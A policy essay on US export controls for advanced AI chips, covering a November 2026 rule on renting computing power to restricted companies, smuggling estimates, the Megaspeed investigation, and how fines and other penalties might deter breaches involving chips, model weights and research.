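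A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

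Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The bureau measures the amount in units of total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip,

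TPP = 2 × R × b

where R is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion such operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The limit is 12,000,000, so the number of chips that reaches it is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, as The National Law Review calculates.

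| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The limit is less than half of what the abandoned January 2025 rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. A restricted company could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about eight months without the company renting it the chips needing a licence. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, but more than Moonshot seems to have needed for Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5.

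A company can't get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several connected buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in all data centres that share work over a network. The company could still use unconnected sites for separate projects.

Suppliers have to check their customers' customers. For example, the rule covers a data centre that rents to a company in Dubai, which then trains a model for a Chinese firm. If the data centre can't or won't show how it screens its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This makes chip sellers, who can refuse to ship, responsible for much of the investigation.

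The rule also has gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Nor does it cover data centres inside the United States, since the chips there haven't been exported. Leaving out American data centres fits poorly with the aim of keeping the computing power from Chinese companies, though American officials may find a Chinese customer easier to monitor in Virginia than in Johor.

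### The five added countries

The same rule generally requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

In the five countries, a buyer with its headquarters or parent company in the United States needs no destination licence, though its supplier must report the shipments monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. If either rents too much computing power to a restricted company, the separate limit on data centres applies.

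The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. When officials review a licence, they consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

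Malaysia had already responded to this kind of pressure. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. This helps to stop smuggling but doesn't restrict renting, because a rented chip stays in Malaysia. Malaysia was still put on the new list, which gives other countries less reason to expect a reward for acting early.

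The controls can also hurt friendly countries. A separate part of the rule limits which designers can have advanced chips made without a licence, and Holland & Knight warns that designers based in Israel will face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

### Whether renting out computing power is an export

The main legal objection is that a data centre exports nothing when it rents out a chip, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only results. The bureau took that view for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law when the bureau issued the rule.

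The government replies that it is regulating the chips, which were exported. Officials have long made export licences depend on what a buyer will do with an item. The bureau also argues that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or rented more than half of their computing power.

The government has the better argument for new shipments. A seller who sends 1,000 chips to Malaysia is plainly exporting them, and asking who will use them goes only slightly further. The bureau can also make a reasonable case when an operator later switches its chips to a Chinese customer, because the regulations treat some changes in how a buyer uses an item abroad as a transfer.

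The bureau's case is weaker where nothing has moved or changed. A data centre that already served restricted companies above the limit has until February 17, 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence if it wants to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without one. Operators who don't comply "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau may be relying more on operators' need for new chips than on its power over the chips they already have.

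The claim about 2023 is the hardest to accept. The National Law Review mocks it as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past deployments contestable. In May 2025 the bureau said that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence use. That would have been an odd description if the arrangement often needed a licence anyway. The bureau nevertheless advises companies that broke its version of the 2023 rule to report themselves, although many of their lawyers had probably told them that what they were doing was legal.

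### How much of this works for weights and research

A common list could include model weights. The January 2025 rule covered weights based on the amount of computing used to train them, and allies could copy that definition. A veto over transfers would also be practical, because developers of closed models rarely send their weights to anyone. Countries that shared the list and the veto could stop a developer in Paris from selling China a copy of a model that the US government had told an American company to withhold.

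But it couldn't stop Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models and would not be members. CoCom's rival was behind in machine tools and computers and had to buy or steal many of the best ones, whereas China can often wait a few months and train its own model.

A veto would work much less well for research findings. Member governments would have to review papers before publication, and American courts would probably not allow that for private researchers. If one member let its universities publish a method, the other members' restraint would achieve nothing, because the method would be available in every country.

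No company in AI research has a position like ASML's in chipmaking. ASML's best machines contain parts from many specialised suppliers, and a rival who obtained one would still need spare parts and engineers to keep it running. A stolen copy of a model's weights works just as well years later, without any help from the developer. The closest equivalent to withholding maintenance is cutting off access to a model over the internet, which the developer can do at any time. Allies could therefore do more by agreeing on whom their companies may serve than by agreeing on what to do after weights have leaked.

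The January 2025 rule, which the bureau never enforced, extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights. To enforce a similar rule, officials would have to prove that a foreign developer had trained its model on American-controlled chips, and the weights carry no reliable record of that. The foreign direct product rule is even harder to apply to a training method, which someone can work out without any American equipment.

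That leaves computing power as the one part of AI development limited by factory output, so chip controls are the main way for allies to slow what they can't forbid directly. But a fixed limit on chips weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in two years the 757 H100s that a restricted company can rent today will do work that now takes nine times as many. Running for a year, they could then train a model about as capable as GPT-5. To keep the limit equally strict, the bureau would have to lower it by then to about 84 H100s, or 11 ordinary servers, and chip sellers would have to investigate thousands of small customers.

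## Finding breaches and punishing them

A limit of 84 chips would be hard to enforce, because hundreds of thousands may already have reached China without anyone stopping them. To enforce any control on AI, officials have to find a breach, identify who was responsible, impose a penalty and decide how the offender can return to normal business. All of this takes evidence, and chips leave much more of it than model weights or research do.

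Someone who smuggles a chip has to buy it, ship it and plug it in, and each step leaves records or witnesses. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may have only its access logs as evidence. Sharing a research method can leave even less evidence, since one person can explain it to another in conversation.

| | Chips | Model weights | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
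| Signs of a breach | Missing hardware; sales and shipping records | Unusual transfers in the developer's logs; a copy that turns up online | A tip-off; a rival using the same method |
| Evidence of who did it | Serial numbers, payments, company ownership | Account records and copied files | Messages and witnesses |
| Possible innocent explanation | The owner moved the hardware legally | A rival trained a similar model | A rival made the same discovery |
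| What officials can recover | The hardware | Only the copies they find | Nothing |

### Looking for missing chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits foreign buyers to see whether they are using American goods as they promised. It made 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the visits. The bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), so each made roughly 65 visits on average.

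With so few officers, the choice of which buyers to visit matters a lot. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found that staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and in spreadsheets. One specialist checked the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back up to five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's guidelines for picking risky shipments. The audit covered goods that might reach Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so it may not describe how the bureau looks for AI chips now.

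Officers rated 544 of the 676 visits in that audit favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94. A favourable rating applies only to the day of the visit, because the owner can move the servers afterwards. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. Frequent location checks would show whether chips had moved between visits, but not who was using them.

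The bureau also needs foreign governments' help to arrange its visits. Once chips reach a data centre in China, American officers can't inspect them without the Chinese government's agreement.

Officials usually have no site to inspect when a case involves weights or research, so they depend more on insiders. In July, *Johnson in Committee* (Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson, 2026) criticised the bureau for lacking whistleblower protections. Adding them would probably help most in cases with the least physical evidence.

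### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total, equal to 2.8 million H100s, because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The smuggled share of that total would be closer to a quarter.

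Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For one, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, then adjusted the total. A simplified version of the calculation is

smuggled chips = A × s / d

where A is the alleged volume, s is the share that really reached China, and d is the share of smuggling that comes to light. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those reached China and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is 564,000. If only a tenth comes to light, it is 1.4 million.

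Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The alleged volume of smuggled chips is also uncertain, because two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of it and prosecutors have not proved either in court.

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how many chips each might sell in a year, which gave a middle figure of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The similarity of the two figures is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, are also broadly similar, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

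This evidence supports the claim that smuggling is large, but little else. The range is too wide for officials to tell whether last year's arrests reduced the trade.

Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US government lifted that restriction. Legal sales may therefore reduce the need for enforcement, but they also give China some of the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold.

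### Staff, money and time

The bureau's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. Kessler told Congress that the unit had more leads than it could handle and asked for $301 million and 669 positions. The whole bureau had $235 million and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

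The request is easy to justify, since CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while the bureau took on new controls against Russia and China. But GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Hundreds of new staff will probably still miss many breaches if they search the same records with the same spreadsheets.

The law gives the bureau five years from a violation to act, and the inspector general says the bureau generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. A breach that officials discover two years late may therefore be hard to punish. The bureau has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years. This would let it finish more cases, but punishing someone nine years after they leak a training method would do nothing to protect the method.

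### The Megaspeed case

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

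In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which meant that American exports to it required a licence.

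The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the handover came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents on the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing alone doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the decision.

The case became a political problem on October 29, 2026, when the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the spying accusations groundless. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23, a week after the Commerce and Justice departments published an account of their investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in that account.

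Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the visit in June 2025, so the need to avoid alerting a suspect, which is sometimes a good reason to delay a listing, did not apply. President Trump attributed the delay to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick being careful not to upset China (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). BIS had listed nobody since October 2025, and the administration had also held off listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

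The listing may also be narrower than it could have been. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, noticed that it left out a footnote that BIS has used to extend such listings to foreign-made goods. Since most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, he doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying them. BIS replied that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly agrees with BIS about advanced chips. It adds that officials will now refuse licences for Megaspeed by default, whereas the new country rules only require a licence.

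### Working out who took weights or a method

Investigators in the Megaspeed case could at least compare sales records with a count of the machines. If stolen weights appear online, their developer can confirm that they match its own files, but that doesn't identify the thief. If the thief runs the model privately, investigators may never see a copy to compare.

Distillation is even harder to prove. A developer may notice accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, but it must then connect the accounts to a company and show that the company trained a model on the answers. Two models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them on much of the same public text.

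Resemblance between research methods is even weaker evidence of a breach, because AI laboratories often arrive at similar ideas. To prove one, officials would normally need a message, a copied document or a witness. They may find such evidence when an employee takes files to a new job, but probably not when she only remembers how the method works.

A government could respond by accepting weaker proof. BIS can already put an organisation on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that it will divert chips, without proving that it has done so. That standard is reasonable for a cloud company with thousands of chips unaccounted for, but it would punish some researchers for independent discoveries if it were applied to a laboratory only because its new model resembled an existing one.

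### The penalties

American officials can fine offenders, prosecute them, stop them from exporting or cut off their supplies. The maximum civil fine under the export control law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay the maximum, $252 million, for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. The size of the fine implies that those exports were worth about $126 million.

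BIS reports that total penalties, civil and criminal, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Most of the rise came from a few big cases. A $95 million fine on Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for almost 90% of civil penalties in 2025. Indictments rose by about 45%, from 112 to 162.

Prison is a more serious threat to individuals than fines, which an employer or a shell company might pay for them. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers, and each faces up to 20 years if convicted. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a front company had moved 400 Nvidia chips to China through other countries and law enforcement had disrupted two more attempts (Fortune (2026)). By November, the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

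Those prosecutions could soon take longer. In November the Justice Department announced a task force that can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. According to the National Law Review, the extra step will probably slow investigations and give defence lawyers another chance to argue their clients' case.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in American exports. It issued 29 of these after criminal convictions in fiscal 2025. For a trading company, a denial order can be worse than a fine because it also stops legal sales.

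The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers, which can be research bodies as well as companies. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, accusing it of developing AI models and chips for the Chinese military, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The listing makes it harder for the academy to buy American chips, but its researchers can still read any paper that American researchers publish.

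Secondary sanctions penalise companies in third countries for dealing with someone already under sanctions. The United States could use them, for example, against a foreign cloud company that hosted a stolen model. They would deter a company with American customers or banks much more than one that does all its business in China.

Losing supplies can do more damage than a fine because it affects everything a company planned to do next. Nvidia needed no court ruling or government order to cut off Megaspeed, which imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. But cutting off supplies works only while the buyer lacks a good substitute.

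### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose a company can earn $10 million from an illegal sale worth $50 million. The largest civil fine is $100 million. If p is the chance that the company will have to pay it, the company's expected gain is

$10 million − p × $100 million.

The sale stops being worthwhile once p is above 10%. When the fine is twice the sale's value, the threshold is half the profit margin, and the margin here is 20%.

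Penalties deter a company less if it pays years later or settles for less than the maximum. The table treats money due in a year as worth about 9% less to the company than money today.

| Fine | Value today | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the sale, paid at once | $100 million | 10% |
| Twice the sale, paid after five years | $62 million | 16% |
| Half the maximum, paid after five years | $31 million | 32% |
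| Four times the sale, paid at once | $200 million | 5% |
| Four times the sale, paid after five years | $124 million | 8% |

The last two rows use the cap from a bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). Senators from both parties have introduced a similar bill. Judging by the table, raising the cap would help about as much as doubling the chance of a fine, and Congress could raise the cap without hiring anyone. But a higher cap doesn't help against a shell company that can't pay the fine.

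Smugglers can also earn far more than 20%. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price. Someone who bought $50 million of chips and sold them for $100 million would make $50 million before expenses. For the fine to deter them, the chance of having to pay it would have to exceed 50% if officials based it on the purchase price, or 25% if they based it on the resale price. Epoch AI's guess is that 25% of smuggling is discovered. Many of those cases never end in a fine, so deterrence probably has to come mostly from the threat of prison.

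The formula for fines may barely work for weights and research. If an employee gives a model to a foreign laboratory for free, twice the value of the transaction could be zero, and the cap would fall back to about $374,000. The government could argue that the weights were worth what they cost to develop, but there is no sale price to settle the question. Congress could fix this by letting judges base the fine on the developer's loss or the recipient's gain.

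### Giving offenders a way back

A company that expects the same punishment whatever it does has little reason to stop a breach or admit to it. BIS can issue a warning instead of a fine. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil cases. Many of those letters probably went to people who had made mistakes and only needed to be told the rules.

Officials also want companies to report their own breaches, but the less likely a company is to be caught, the larger the discount they must offer for confessing. A company facing a $100 million fine and a 25% chance of detection expects to lose $25 million by staying silent. If it cares only about money, it will confess only if doing so reduces the fine to less than $25 million, a discount of more than 75%. If the chance of detection is 2%, as it might be for a leaked research method, the discount has to exceed 98%. Self-reporting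 therefore works best for breaches that officials already have a fair chance of finding.

For chips, officials can set clear conditions for lifting a penalty. When officers can't complete an end-use check, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, and the buyer's obvious remedy is to allow the check. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, and one in Megaspeed's position could support its case by accounting for the missing hardware.

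A laboratory accused of holding stolen model weights cannot prove that it no longer has them. It can delete a copy while inspectors watch, but nobody can confirm that it was the only one. Officials would have to keep the penalty in place, accept regular inspections instead, or lift the penalty once the model was too old to matter. Staff cannot unlearn a stolen method, so a penalty for using one should probably have a fixed end date.

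### Where enforcement has worked best

BIS has had its clearest successes against companies like Cadence and Applied Materials. Both are American, keep detailed sales records and have the money to pay a fine. They also need BIS's permission for much of their future business, so they can't easily ignore it. American officials had a similar advantage over Toshiba in the 1980s because it needed the American market.

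Thieves and smugglers often have none of these ties, which is a reason to put more of the duty on whoever legally holds the advance. The November rule on data centres does this for chips by making suppliers investigate their customers. A law could likewise require AI developers to log every copy of their models' weights, limit who can access them and report a theft within days. Officials could check compliance by inspecting a company in San Francisco, without finding a hidden server abroad.

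Governments should then penalize developers for failing to keep the logs or report the theft, rather than for being robbed. A developer that expected a large fine for a stolen model would have a strong reason not to report the theft, and officials would lose the few days in which they might still find the copy.

This approach helps much less with research. A company can record who opened a file, but not what its engineers remember or tell their friends. A university that publishes its work has no secret to protect. The government can punish someone for leaking a method mainly when a contract or grant required that person to keep it secret and a message or witness can prove the breach.
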